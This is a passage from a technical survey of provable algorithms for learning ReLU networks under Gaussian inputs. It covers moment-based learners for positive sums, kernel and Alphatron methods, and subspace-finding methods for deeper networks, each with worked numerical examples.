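Diakonikolas and colleagues solve this with complex probes u = a + ib, where a and b are independent Gaussian vectors. They replace half of the 2p copies of u with its complex conjugate, so each unit's weight is |wᵢ·u|²ᵖ, which is still a positive real number.

To see why this helps, take p = 2 and suppose that the sampling error contains a multiple of the identity matrix. Contracting the identity with two copies of u gives u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d². For a real Gaussian probe, the squares are all positive and their sum is close to d. For a complex probe, the squares point in random directions in the complex plane and mostly cancel, leaving a sum of order √d. Scale both kinds of probe so that the contraction with a true weight vector has mean square 1, and scale the identity to length one. The contracted error then has mean square (d + 2)/3 with real probes and 1 with complex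 probes. At d = 1000 the mean square is 334 times as large with real probes, and for larger p the ratio grows roughly like d^(p/2).

Even a tensor of degree 12 has 10³⁶ entries when d = 1000, far too many to store. The algorithm therefore compresses the tensors, using a method that Diakonikolas and Kane introduced in 2025. The k tensors wᵢ^⊗p span a space of at most k dimensions, so k numbers are enough to describe any tensor in that space.

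The learner finds this space one degree at a time. It starts from a k-dimensional description at degree r − 1 and adds an index with d possible values to get a kd-dimensional space. It then estimates a kd × kd moment matrix on that space and keeps the top k eigenvectors as the description at degree r. With k = 10 and d = 1000, this matrix has 10⁸ entries, as does the compressed form of the tensor that the learner finally contracts with the probes. The variance of the estimates grows like 2^O(p), which is polynomial in k/λ because p is of order log(k/λ).

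**Refinement.** An error of 8° is too large for accurate prediction, but running the coarse step at a higher precision would again take more than polynomial time. The algorithm instead magnifies the neighbourhood of each candidate v. It keeps an example (x, y) with probability

exp(−(γ⁻² − 1)(v·x)²/2)

and discards it otherwise. This keeps a fraction γ of the data, and the remaining inputs are still Gaussian, but with a standard deviation of γ instead of 1 along v. Stretching them by a factor of 1/γ along v makes them standard Gaussian again. In the stretched coordinates the labels still come from a positive sum of ReLUs, but the part of every weight vector that points along v has shrunk by a factor of γ.

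Suppose w is 5° away from v. Its component along v is 0.996 and its perpendicular component is 0.087. With γ = 0.001, the component along v shrinks to about 0.001 and the perpendicular one stays the same. The new weight vector is then less than 1° away from the direction in which v has to move to reach w. But only one example in 1,000 remains, and the unit's output weight is effectively about 11 times smaller, so the coarse step now has to detect units with smaller output weights.

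Running the coarse step on this new problem gives a list of possible directions for moving v. Suppose v is within an angle r of w or −w. The algorithm rotates v by 4r/5 in each listed direction and its opposite. If w is between 3r/5 and r away, rotating in exactly the right direction would bring v within r/5 of w. The error in the direction adds at most 2r/5, so at least one new candidate is within 3r/5 of w. If v was already that close, the algorithm keeps it as a candidate. Three steps reduce the bound on the angle from r to 0.216r.

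**Testing.** Refinement produces many useless candidates. To remove them, the learner applies the Hermite identity with each candidate v as the test direction, which gives Σ βᵢ (cos θᵢ)^q for an even degree q, where θᵢ is the angle between v and ±wᵢ. At degree 1,000, a single unit with output weight 1 at an angle of 5° contributes 0.022. Ten such units at 10° together contribute about 0.000002, nearly 10,000 times less. A threshold between these values separates candidates that are close to some weight vector from those that are not. The test requires positive output weights because a negative term could cancel the contribution of a nearby unit.

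The bound on the number of examples the test needs is fully polynomial but far from practical. With the constants that Diakonikolas and colleagues choose, the bound for a single test grows like (k/ε₀)⁸¹⁰, ignoring logarithmic factors and the failure probability. They note that they made some constants smaller than necessary, and a tighter choice would lower this exponent considerably.

**Pruning.** Several of the remaining candidates may be close to the same weight vector. Without pruning, if each candidate produced 1,000 new ones per round, one candidate would become 10⁴⁵ after 15 rounds. The algorithm therefore goes through the list and keeps a candidate only if it is more than about twice the current radius away from every candidate already kept. This leaves at most k candidates, because two near the same weight vector are too close together for both to stay. A good candidate may be discarded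 in favour of a neighbour, which makes the guaranteed angle about three times larger. Each round first reduces the angle to 0.216·r, so even after this increase it shrinks by about 35%. For k = 10 and ε = 0.01, it reaches ε₀ after about 15 rounds.

**Regression.** The learner now has at most k directions vⱼ, and the weight vector of each unit that matters is close to one of them, up to sign. The learner subtracts the estimated linear part from the labels and uses least squares to fit the remainder with a non-negative combination of the functions |vⱼ·x|. This problem is convex, so standard methods find the best coefficients. Units that are close to the same vⱼ share its coefficient.

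### Zheng's theorem and method

Zheng proves a similar result for positive sums whose output weights add up to at most 1. The labels may be noisy, as long as their average at each input x is F(x). With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a positive sum of at most k + min(k, d) ReLUs with squared error at most ε. The number of examples and the running time are polynomial in d, k, 1/ε and log(1/δ), and grow in proportion to 1 + σ², where σ² bounds the noise variance averaged over inputs. The noise may depend on the input, and its variance may be unbounded at some inputs. Diakonikolas and colleagues also extend their algorithm to noisy labels, but they assume the noise is independent of the input.

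For k = 10 and d = 1000, Zheng's algorithm returns a network of up to 20 ReLUs with positive output weights, so its hypothesis is convex and never negative, like the target. The algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues returns a linear function plus absolute values, and this sum can be negative at some inputs because of estimation errors.

The limit of k + min(k, d) follows from linear algebra. Suppose the learner has s directions vⱼ that span r dimensions, and uses both ReLU(vⱼ·x) and ReLU(−vⱼ·x) for each. These 2s functions are linear combinations of s absolute values and r linear functions, so they span at most s + r dimensions. Any non-negative combination of them therefore equals a non-negative combination of at most s + r of them.

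Both methods compress high-degree moments, localise the inputs around candidate directions and prune the results, but they do so differently. Zheng stores the compressed moments as a tensor train, a chain of small arrays from which any entry of the large tensor can be computed. The projections in this chain are exactly orthonormal even when the estimates behind them are inaccurate, so the squared errors of the stages add up. To find a direction, Zheng applies a sequence of Gaussian contractions that gradually concentrate on one group of nearby weight vectors, whereas Diakonikolas and colleagues raise a single complex probe to a high power. The sequential version tolerates small deviations of the average label from a positive sum, which Zheng uses for a separate guarantee on arbitrary labels. Zheng's paper appeared first. Diakonikolas and colleagues write that they had developed their ideas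 over more than two years and published earlier than planned because of the overlap.

### Output weights of both signs

For sums with positive and negative output weights, the known algorithms are much slower. Chen, Dou, Goel, Klivans and Meka (2023) gave the first algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε for every fixed k, without conditions on the weight vectors. Chen and Narayanan (2024) improved the time to (dk/ε)^O(k²), and Diakonikolas and Kane (2024) improved it to (dk/ε)^O(k), where the exponent still grows with the number of hidden units, k. With d = 1000, k = 10, ε = 0.1 and the hidden constants set to 1, the last two bounds are 10⁵⁰⁰ and 10⁵⁰.

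The method for positive sums fails here because the moments can cancel. Consider

G(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|/√2 − |x₁ − x₂|/√2

which is a sum of eight ReLUs. It equals 0.59 at (1, 1) and −0.41 at (1, 0), so it is clearly not the zero function. But its average is zero because the four coefficients cancel. Its degree-2 moments are zero too, since the two axes and the two diagonals give the same degree-2 matrix and enter with opposite signs. Its odd moments vanish because G(−x) = G(x). The first moment that distinguishes G from zero has degree 4.

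With more units, the moments can be zero up to higher degrees. If n is even and the n directions are evenly spaced in a plane with alternating signs, every moment below degree n is zero. The algorithm for positive sums uses degrees that grow only logarithmically in k/λ, so for large networks of this kind, M(u) is zero for every probe u and its eigenvectors contain no information about the network.

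Cancellation also causes trouble with only two units. Suppose two weight vectors are 1° apart and have output weights 100 and −100. The units' combined output has a root mean square of about 1.2, so the learner cannot ignore them. But if it tests the first weight vector as a candidate at degree 10, the test value is about 0.15, whereas it would be almost 200 if both output weights were 100. The test value can therefore be small even when there are weight vectors nearby, and the learner may discard the candidates it needs.

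Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that their algorithm needs only averages of the label times a function of the input, and that known lower bounds rule out fully polynomial algorithms of this kind for general sums. A learner that can choose its own inputs and ask for their labels can avoid this limit, and Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for that setting that works even with biases. It remains open whether random Gaussian examples are enough for a fully polynomial algorithm when the network has output weights of both signs and no biases.

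## Learning deeper networks with kernels

Unlike the moment methods for one hidden layer, which need Gaussian inputs, kernel methods work for any distribution over inputs of length at most one. They also extend to several hidden layers if the weights are bounded. They solve a convex problem to fit a polynomial that predicts almost as well as the network, without trying to recover the hidden units. For ReLU networks, the running time is exponential in 1/ε and grows steeply with depth.

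### Fitting a polynomial instead of a network

The idea is easiest to see in a network that uses the square z² in place of the ReLU. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014) observed in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* that each hidden layer of squares doubles the degree, so a network with D hidden layers is a polynomial of degree at most 2^D. A polynomial is a weighted sum of products of input coordinates, such as x₁x₂ or x₃². The learner can compute all products of degree at most 2^D for every example, then find their coefficients by ordinary linear regression. With d inputs, the running time is polynomial in d^(2^D), and therefore polynomial in d for any fixed depth. But with 1000 inputs and three hidden layers, there are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ products.

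A kernel lets the learner fit a polynomial without writing out the products. Let ψ(x) be the vector of all products of up to m coordinates of x, with a separate entry for each order of the factors. For d = 1000 and m = 10, it has about 10³⁰ entries. Yet the inner product of two such vectors is simply

K(x, x′) = 1 + x·x′ + (x·x′)² + … + (x·x′)^m

This function K is the kernel, and computing it takes one inner product of the original inputs and a few powers. Every polynomial of degree m has the form h(x) = ⟨v, ψ(x)⟩ for some coefficient vector v. The learner looks for the v with the smallest training loss in the kernel ball, the set of all v with squared length at most B. The best v is a weighted sum of the training vectors ψ(xᵢ), because any part of v perpendicular to all of them makes v longer without changing its predictions on the training data. So h(x) = Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x), and the learner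 solves a convex problem with one unknown αᵢ per training example.

The number of examples needed depends on B and on the largest value of K(x, x), which is m + 1 on the unit ball. It does not depend on the number of entries in ψ(x) either, as Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) recall in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*. How hard a network is to learn therefore depends mainly on how long a coefficient vector must be to approximate it.

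### Approximating a single ReLU

Between −1 and 1, the polynomial 1/16 + t/2 + t²/2 stays within 1/16 of ReLU(t). If w and x have length at most one, then w·x lies in this range, so substituting t = w·x gives a polynomial in x that approximates ReLU(w·x) equally well on the whole unit ball. Raising the degree reduces the error, but only slowly, because polynomials are smooth and the ReLU has a kink at zero. *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time* (Goel, Kanade and colleagues, 2016) uses a classical theorem of Jackson to reach error ε with a degree of order 1/ε, and essentially no lower degree is enough.

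The coefficients also grow with the degree. If p(t) = Σ βⱼtʲ, the vector v that represents p(w·x) has squared length at most Σ βⱼ², which is about 0.5 for the quadratic above. For a polynomial of degree m with values between −1 and 1, Goel and colleagues bound this sum by (m + 1)·(4e)^(2m), which grows about 118-fold with each extra degree. With m of order 1/ε, the squared length B is 2^O(1/ε), and so is the number of examples. This gives the running time of 2^O(1/ε) for a single ReLU, which remains polynomial in d as long as ε is at least of order 1/log d.

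The sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), has no kink, and a polynomial of degree of order log(1/ε) is enough to approximate it, with B polynomial in 1/ε. Goel and colleagues can therefore learn one hidden layer of k sigmoids in fully polynomial time if all the weight vectors, including the output weights, have length at most one. For k ReLUs under the same condition, the time is 2^O(√k/ε), apart from factors polynomial in d. The √k appears because the absolute values of the k output weights can sum to √k, so the total approximation error can be √k times that of a single unit.

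### Stacking layers

Zhang, Lee and Jordan (2015), in *ℓ1-regularized Neural Networks are Improperly Learnable in Polynomial Time*, handle several hidden layers by applying a kernel repeatedly. Their kernel 1/(2 − x·x′) is a weighted sum of all powers of x·x′, so it covers polynomials of every degree. To add a hidden layer, they replace x·x′ in this formula with the kernel's current value. If x·x′ = 1/2, the kernel values for one, two and three hidden layers are 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5.

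Their theorem assumes that inputs have length at most one, first-layer weight vectors have length at most L, and the absolute values of the weights entering any later unit sum to at most L. The learner's loss is then within ε of the best such network's, for any distribution of examples. The running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε and F(D, L), a bound on the length of v that does not depend on the number of hidden units.

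The activation function must equal its power series. The ReLU doesn't because of its kink, so Zhang and colleagues use a smoothed version. F(D, L) is finite for this function but enormous. For L = 3, their bound is about 4 × 10²⁷ with one hidden layer. Each additional layer puts the previous bound into an exponent, so with two hidden layers the bound has more than 10⁵⁵ digits. In experiments, they limited the length of v to 100 instead of using this bound. After training on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the kernel for four hidden layers misclassified 3.1% of test images, compared with 5.0% for a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and 2.1% for a convolutional network.

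Goel and colleagues extended this approach to exact ReLUs by replacing each one with a polynomial of finite degree. An error in one layer can grow by a factor of up to W in the next, where W bounds the sum of the absolute weights entering a unit. With D hidden layers, each ReLU therefore needs an accuracy of about ε/(D·W^D), which takes a degree m of order M·D·W^D/ε, where M bounds the size of the inputs to each unit. Placing one polynomial of degree m inside another gives degree m², so D layers give degree m^D. The running time is

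poly(d) · 2^((c·M·D·W^D/ε)^D)

where c depends on the loss function. Even with c, M and W all equal to 1, the exponential factor soon becomes astronomical:

| Hidden layers | Exponent at ε = 0.1 | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10³ |
| 2 | 400 | 10¹²⁰ |
| 3 | 27,000 | 10⁸¹²⁸ |

Chandrasekaran and colleagues avoid raising 1/ε to the power D by approximating the network as a single Lipschitz function of the k weighted sums in its first hidden layer, instead of replacing one unit at a time. Their exponent is of order k^1.5·2^D/ε, up to logarithmic factors. For three hidden layers, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2,500 instead of 27,000. But the exponent grows with the width of the network, reaching about 2.5 million at k = 1000. Their theorem also covers test data from a different distribution, where the learner may refuse to answer, but this requires extra conditions on the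 training inputs.

### Alphatron

A non-linear function applied to the network's output would count as another layer in these constructions and make them slower. Goel and Klivans (2017), in *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time*, handle it with much less computation when the labels are correct on average, meaning that the average label at x is u(N(x)). Here N is a network with one hidden layer, and u is a known non-decreasing function with values between 0 and 1 and Lipschitz constant at most L. For example, u can be a sigmoid or a ReLU capped at 1. The "two nonlinear layers" in the title are the hidden layer of N and the output unit that applies u.

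Their algorithm, Alphatron, takes n training examples and a kernel, scaled so that K(x, x) is at most 1:

1. Set the coefficients α₁, …, αₙ to zero.
2. In each round, let the current prediction be h(x) = u(Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ)).
3. For every training example, add (yᵢ − h(xᵢ))/(L·n) to αᵢ.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, compare the predictions from all rounds on separate examples and return the one with the smallest squared error.

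Suppose L = 1 and n = 100, and the prediction for an example with label 0.9 is 0.5. Line 3 then raises the example's coefficient by 0.004, which raises the sum inside u at that input and at similar ones. Gradient descent on the squared loss would also multiply this step by the slope of u, which Alphatron leaves out. Where u is flat, the slope is zero, so under gradient descent the example would have no effect, however wrong its prediction.

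The update works because u is monotone. Let s be the current sum inside u at some input and s* the correct one. If u(s) is too low, s must be too low as well, so raising it is right. Since u cannot change faster than L times its input, s is also wrong by at least |u(s*) − u(s)|/L. Together these facts give the inequality behind the proof:

(u(s*) − u(s))·(s* − s) ≥ (u(s*) − u(s))²/L

A function such as u(s) = s² breaks this rule. If s = −0.5 and s* = −1, the prediction 0.25 is below the correct value of 1, but raising s towards zero lowers the prediction further.

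Averaging the inequality over the examples shows that each round brings the coefficient vector closer to one that approximates N. Ignoring noise and approximation error, the squared distance between the two vectors falls each round by at least the current prediction error divided by L². This squared distance starts at no more than B, so the prediction error can stay above ε for at most B·L²/ε rounds. If the hidden layer has k sigmoids, B is small enough for the algorithm to run in time polynomial in d, k, L and 1/ε. If it has k ReLUs, the running time is 2^O(kL/ε) times a polynomial in d.

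### Which labels the guarantees allow

Convex fitting over a kernel ball does not require the labels to come from a network. The ball contains a polynomial close to every network in the class, including the one that fits best, and the learner finds the function in the ball with the smallest loss on the sample. The result is an agnostic guarantee of OPT + ε. Goel and colleagues also clip the predictions to the range of the labels, because a function in the kernel ball can take values as large as √((m + 1)·B). The main theorems differ in the labels they allow:

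| Source | Network | Labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livni and colleagues | D hidden layers of squares | Arbitrary, with a convex loss | polynomial in d^(2^D) |
| Livni and colleagues | One hidden layer of sigmoids | The sign of the network's output, which is never between −1 and 1 | polynomial in d^(4L·ln(11L² + 1))/ε |
| Zhang and colleagues | D hidden layers of smoothed ReLUs | Arbitrary, with a convex loss | polynomial in d, 1/ε and F(D, L) |
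| Goel and colleagues | D hidden layers of ReLUs | Arbitrary within a fixed range | poly(d)·2^((c·M·D·W^D/ε)^D) |
| Goel and Klivans | One hidden layer of k ReLUs and a monotone output | Correct on average at every input | poly(d)·2^O(kL/ε) |

The results in the second and last rows are not agnostic. In the sigmoid theorem of Livni and colleagues, L bounds the sum of the absolute weights and bias at each unit, and for L = 3 the power of d is already about 55. The proof approximates the network to within 1/2 by a polynomial. This polynomial always has the correct sign, so it separates the two labels perfectly, but a few flipped labels can make perfect separation impossible.

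Alphatron tolerates zero-mean noise, even if its size depends on the input, because the errors yᵢ − u(N(xᵢ)) average out over a large sample. Errors chosen by an adversary do not average out, and if the adversary changes a fraction η of the labels, the same proof bounds the error only by about 2√B·L·η. For B = 10⁶, L = 1 and η = 0.01, this bound is 20, which is useless when all labels lie between 0 and 1. Convex fitting is not an alternative here, because u makes the squared loss non-convex in v.

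For the same ε, the agnostic guarantee needs a polynomial of higher degree than the clean-label guarantee. If a polynomial stays within a of the best network, its squared loss is at most OPT + 2a·√OPT + a². With clean labels OPT is zero, so a = √ε is enough, which for a single ReLU requires a degree of order 1/√ε. If OPT is a positive constant, a has to be of order ε and the degree of order 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, these degrees are 10 and 100, up to constant factors. There is a similar gap between the proper learners for k ReLUs that Goel and colleagues give in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*. The exponent in their running time is of order k⁵/ε² for arbitrary labels and k³/ε, up to logarithmic factors, when some network fits perfectly.

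### Corrupted inputs inside and outside the ball

On the unit ball, convex fitting also tolerates corrupted inputs, by the same counting argument that gives 2η for classifiers. Suppose the target is a ReLU network with outputs between 0 and 1, and an adversary replaces a fraction η of the examples. The learner discards inputs outside the ball and clips labels to between 0 and 1. The polynomial that approximates the target then has an average loss of at most about η on the corrupted sample, so the fitted function does too. The clean examples that the adversary removed can add about another η, as before, so the fitted function's error on new inputs is at most 2η + ε, given enough examples.

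This bound holds at any depth, but it is weak in high dimensions. If x is uniformly distributed on the unit sphere in 1000 dimensions and w has length one, w·x is typically about 0.03 in size, and the average squared output of the ReLU is 0.0005. For η = 0.01 the bound is 0.02, which is 40 times the error of always predicting zero. Scaling the inputs to length √d makes the outputs larger, but the approximating polynomial then needs a degree of order √d/ε, and the running time becomes 2^O(√d/ε). Efficient algorithms for deeper networks under Gaussian inputs therefore search instead for the directions on which the network depends.

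Discarding inputs outside the ball is safe only because the theorems assume that clean inputs never fall there. The approximation fails outside the ball. At t = 100, the quadratic 1/16 + t/2 + t²/2 is about 5,050, while the ReLU is 100. One such example among 100,000, even with a correct label, adds about 245 to the polynomial's average squared loss, which pulls the fit away from that polynomial.

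With Gaussian inputs, checking an input's length can miss harmful outliers. In 1000 dimensions, a typical input has length about 32, but its component along any fixed direction w is usually about 1 in size. An adversary can add an input x of the same length that points along w. The tenth power of w·x is then about 10¹⁵, so learners that fit polynomials to Gaussian data must find and remove such outliers.

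## Learning deeper networks by finding the directions they depend on

The output of a deep network depends on the input x only through the weighted sums in the first hidden layer. If the weight vectors of that layer span K dimensions, the label depends only on the projection of x onto this K-dimensional space, however many layers follow. Such a network is called a multi-index model, and the space is called its hidden subspace. With 1000 input coordinates and K = 2, moving x in any of the 998 perpendicular directions leaves the label unchanged. A learner that finds the two relevant directions reduces the problem to two dimensions, where exhaustive search is feasible.

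K is at most the number of units in the first hidden layer, but it can be much smaller. For example, if the first layer has a hundred weight vectors that all lie in one plane, K = 2. If the first layer contains d linearly independent weight vectors, K equals d, and finding the directions doesn't reduce the dimension of the problem. The two main algorithms of this kind assume standard Gaussian inputs, clean labels and no biases, and work for any number of hidden layers.

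### Keeping only the largest labels

Chen and colleagues published the first of these algorithms in 2020. Earlier methods for two or more hidden layers took time exponential in d, even for networks of constant size. The new algorithm keeps only the examples whose label exceeds a threshold τ in absolute value. It then looks for directions in which the inputs of these examples are more spread out than a Gaussian.

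Take a single ReLU with a weight vector w of length one, and set τ = 2. The label exceeds 2 when w·x does, which happens for 2.3% of inputs. Among these, the average of (w·x)² is

1 + 2φ(2)/P(w·x > 2) = 1 + 2 × 0.0540/0.02275 ≈ 5.75

where φ is the density of the bell curve. In a direction u perpendicular to w, u·x is independent of the label, so selecting examples by their label does not change its distribution, and the average of (u·x)² is still 1. The top eigenvector of the second-moment matrix of the selected inputs is therefore w.

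With 100,000 examples in 1000 dimensions, about 2,275 pass the threshold. In a sample of that size, chance alone raises the measured second moment to about 2.8 in some irrelevant direction, still well below 5.75.

Thresholding also avoids the cancellation that makes Hermite moments fail. In the earlier example, G(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|/√2 − |x₁ − x₂|/√2, every Hermite moment below degree 4 is zero. But |G| exceeds 1 on about 0.7% of inputs, and on those inputs the second moment of x is about 4.6 in every direction of the (x₁, x₂) plane. The threshold is a non-linear function of the label, so lower bounds for algorithms that only average the label times a function of x don't apply.

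Chen and Meka had already used a threshold to learn polynomials that depend on a few directions. Slicing data by label goes back to 1991, when Li introduced it as sliced inverse regression.

### Why depth does not matter

For any multi-index model, directions outside the hidden subspace still have a second moment of 1 after the selection. Chen and colleagues must still show that some direction inside the subspace has a larger second moment, and for this they need two properties of the network.

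The first is the Lipschitz constant Λ. A network without biases is zero at the origin, so its output is at most Λ times the length of the projection of x onto the hidden subspace. If the label exceeds τ = Λ√(2K), the squared length of that projection must be more than 2K, compared with an average of K over all inputs. For the selected examples, the second moments along K perpendicular directions of the subspace therefore sum to more than 2K, so at least one is greater than 2.

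This argument works only if some labels exceed the threshold. Homogeneity, the second property, means that doubling the input doubles the output, so a network that is not zero everywhere exceeds any threshold if the input is long enough in the right direction.

Chen and colleagues also bound how often this happens. Let σ² be the average squared output. For at least a fraction σ²/(2KΛ²) of directions in the subspace, the output at distance 1 from the origin is at least σ/√(2K) in absolute value. Along such a direction, the label exceeds τ once the squared length of the projection is greater than 4K²Λ²/σ². For K = 2 and Λ = σ = 1, this happens for at least one input in 12,000. For K = 10, the guaranteed fraction is about 5 × 10⁻⁸¹. The number of layers and their widths do not appear in the calculation.

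### Finding the remaining directions

The argument guarantees only one direction. After that, the same threshold may be of little use, because the direction already found can account for nearly all the large labels. Consider

F(x) = 5|x₁| + G(x₂, x₃)

which has K = 3 and a Lipschitz constant of about 5.1. At the threshold Λ√(2K) ≈ 12.5, the second moment of the selected inputs is about 8 along x₁ but only about 1.02 in the (x₂, x₃) plane. In 1000 dimensions, it would take hundreds of millions of examples to tell 1.02 from 1.

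Chen and colleagues therefore apply the threshold to the part of y that the known directions don't explain. If W is the subspace found so far and x_W is the projection of x onto it, they keep the examples for which |y − F(x_W)| exceeds τ. In the example, F(x_W) is 5|x₁|, so the difference equals G(x₂, x₃). With τ = 1, the second moment in the (x₂, x₃) plane is again about 4.6, and 300,000 examples are more than enough to detect it.

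The difference F(x) − F(x_W) is homogeneous, and its size is at most Λ times the length of the part of the projection that lies outside W. If its average square is below the allowed error, the learner can stop. Otherwise, these two properties let us apply the earlier proof to it. In the example, the average square of G is about 0.12, so the learner can ignore x₂ and x₃ if the allowed error is 0.2, but not if it is 0.05. Stopping early also means the learner doesn't have to find directions that hardly affect the label, which would be impossible with a sample of reasonable size.

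The learner does not know F, so Chen and colleagues try every network in a fine grid of candidates on W, one of which must be close to F(x_W). The label and each candidate's prediction depend only on directions in the hidden subspace, so even a bad candidate leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. Any eigenvector with a large eigenvalue is therefore close to the hidden subspace, whichever candidate produced it.

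The harder part is to show that a good candidate selects nearly the same examples as F(x_W) would. The proof writes each network as a maximum of minimums of linear functions, which is possible for every continuous piecewise linear function. For example,

max(0, |x₁| − |x₂|) = max(0, min(x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), min(x₂ − x₁, −x₁ − x₂))

Slightly changing one of these linear functions can move an example across the threshold only if that function's value crosses the threshold. With m linear functions, each off by at most η, the two selections differ on at most an O(ηm²/τ) fraction of inputs.

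It matters that this bound is proportional to η, because each new direction is slightly wrong and its error affects the search for the next one. Reaching an error of 0.01 after ten rounds would require an initial error of 10⁻¹² if every round multiplied the error by 10, but 10⁻²⁰⁴⁸ if every round took its square root.

When the product of the weight matrices' norms is bounded by a constant, the algorithm needs d·exp(O(K³/ε² + KS)) examples, where S is the total number of hidden units. It runs in time d²·exp(O(K³S²/ε² + KS³)), up to logarithmic factors. The S² comes from the grid, because a network with S hidden units can have about S² weights and the learner has to try combinations of values for all of them. For K = 2 and ε = 0.1, the exponent in the running time, ignoring the constant in the O(·), is about 336,000 when S = 20 and about 10 million when S = 100.

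### Cells instead of candidate networks

In their 2025 work on real-valued multi-index models, Diakonikolas and colleagues avoided the grid of networks by dividing the subspace found so far into small cubes. A Lipschitz function is almost constant within each cube, so the learner can identify unusual labels without the value of F(x_W).

In the example F(x) = 5|x₁| + G(x₂, x₃), suppose the learner has found x₁ and looks at the cell where x₁ is between 1 and 1.01. The first term is then between 5 and 5.05, so any label above 6.05 means that G(x₂, x₃) is greater than 1. The learner can find the remaining directions by comparing labels within the cell, without needing a candidate for F.

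For clean labels, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw new examples. Divide the subspace found so far into cubes and the range of labels into short intervals. In the first round, a single cell contains all the inputs.
2. For each cube and interval, take the examples in the cube and fit a quadratic polynomial p to the indicator of the interval, which is 1 if the label lies in the interval and 0 otherwise. The polynomial may use only the coordinates perpendicular to the subspace.
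3. Compute the influence matrix of each polynomial, which is the average of ∇p∇pᵀ. For a direction u of length one, uᵀ(∇p∇pᵀ)u is the squared slope of p along u. Add up the matrices, weighting each by the probability of its cube.
4. Add an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue to the subspace and go back to step 1. Stop after about K rounds.
5. Divide the final subspace into cubes and estimate the average label in each. The hypothesis is the piecewise constant function with these values.

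In a simplified example with a single ReLU and one wide interval of labels above 2, the best quadratic fit in the first round is p = 0.023 + 0.054z + 0.054(z² − 1), where z = w·x. Its slope along w is 0.054 + 0.108z, and the average square of that slope is about 0.015. The slope is zero in every direction perpendicular to w, so the influence matrix is about 0.015·wwᵀ, and w is its only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue.

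The number of rounds is small because clean labels contain no misleading signals, which keeps each new vector almost entirely in the hidden subspace. Each vector is also perpendicular to the earlier ones, and a K-dimensional space has room for only K such vectors. With adversarial labels, some vectors may be useless, so the algorithm needs many more.

Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025) first developed the search for classifiers, in *Robust Learning of Multi-index Models via Iterative Subspace Approximation*. A single pass over the data may not be enough. For example, let the label be 1 if x₁ > 0 and |x₂| > 0.5, or if x₁ < 0 and |x₂| < 1.61, and −1 otherwise. Among the examples with label 1, x₂ has mean 0 and second moment 1.00, just as it does overall, so the learner cannot detect the label's dependence on x₂ from moments up to degree 2. But x₁ has a mean of about −0.15, so the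 learner can find x₁ first. After splitting the data by the sign of x₁, it can also find x₂, whose second moment among examples with label 1 is 1.57 where x₁ > 0 and 0.61 where x₁ < 0.

### What the sample bound says

For a target with an average squared output of 1, the algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues reaches squared error ε with

d²·2^O(K³Λ²/ε²)

examples and a running time polynomial in this number. Here d is the number of inputs, K the dimension of the hidden subspace and Λ the Lipschitz constant. The number of hidden units, the depth and the norms of the individual weight matrices do not appear. A network with a million hidden units costs no more than one with ten, provided K and Λ are the same. The theorem in fact covers every homogeneous Lipschitz function of K directions, whether or not a small network computes it. In return, the learner is improper: it returns a table of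 values, whereas Chen and colleagues return a ReLU network.

The exponent contains K³ because the proof divides up to K dimensions into cubes with a side of about exp(−K²Λ²/ε²), up to a constant in the exponent. The cubes are this small because the informative examples may be that rare, and dividing up to K dimensions this finely multiplies the exponent by K. The factor d² comes from fitting quadratic polynomials, which have about d²/2 coefficients. Diakonikolas and colleagues remark that estimating only the top eigenvectors would reduce this factor to d. Other kinds of target may need polynomials of degree m > 2, which raises the factor to d^O(m), and Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound for SQ algorithms.

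The table gives the bound for d = 1000 with the hidden constant set to 1. A single ReLU must be multiplied by √2 to have an average square of 1, so its Λ² is 2.

| Target | ε | K³Λ²/ε² | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ReLU (K = 1, Λ² = 2) | 0.5 | 8 | 3 × 10⁸ |
| Single ReLU (K = 1, Λ² = 2) | 0.1 | 200 | 10⁶⁶ |
| K = 2, Λ = 1 | 0.5 | 32 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| K = 2, Λ = 1 | 0.1 | 800 | 10²⁴⁷ |
| K = 10, Λ = 1 | 0.5 | 4,000 | 10¹²¹⁰ |

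Only the first row is feasible, and ordinary linear regression already achieves an error of 0.18 on that target. A smaller Lipschitz constant Λ lowers the exponent, but never below K²/ε², because an average square of 1 requires Λ² to be at least 1/K.

The exponent may be partly an artefact of how the theorems are stated. Chen and colleagues' formal theorem has K³Λ²/ε² in the exponent, but it reaches a squared error of ε² rather than ε. For a squared error of 0.1, K = 2 and Λ = 1, that term is therefore 80 instead of 800, although their bound also has the terms that depend on network size.

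Under the newer bound, the number of examples grows slowly with the number of inputs d. Doubling d multiplies it by four, whatever K is. Diakonikolas and Kane proved a bound of (dk/ε)^O(k) for one hidden layer in 2024, and doubling d with k = 10 multiplies that bound by about 1,000. But the part of the newer bound that doesn't depend on d is so large that, with K = k = 10, Λ = 1, ε = 0.1 and all hidden constants set to 1, the newer bound is smaller only when d exceeds 10³⁷⁶⁰.

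The search can succeed with far less data than the bound requires, as it does for the single ReLU. Much of the gap comes from the threshold. In the example 5|x₁| + G(x₂, x₃), the search finds the last two directions from 300,000 examples when the threshold is 1. Chen and colleagues' proof has to work for every network with the same Lipschitz constant, so it uses a threshold of at least 10 at this stage, and |G| exceeds 10 on fewer than one input in 10¹²⁹.

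Once the learner knows the subspace, fitting the function is feasible for very small K. To ensure that a function with Λ = 1 varies by at most 0.1 within each cube, the cubes need sides of length 0.1/√K. If each coordinate runs from −3 to 3, this requires about 7,200 cubes for K = 2 and 6 × 10²² for K = 10.

### Biases and other input distributions

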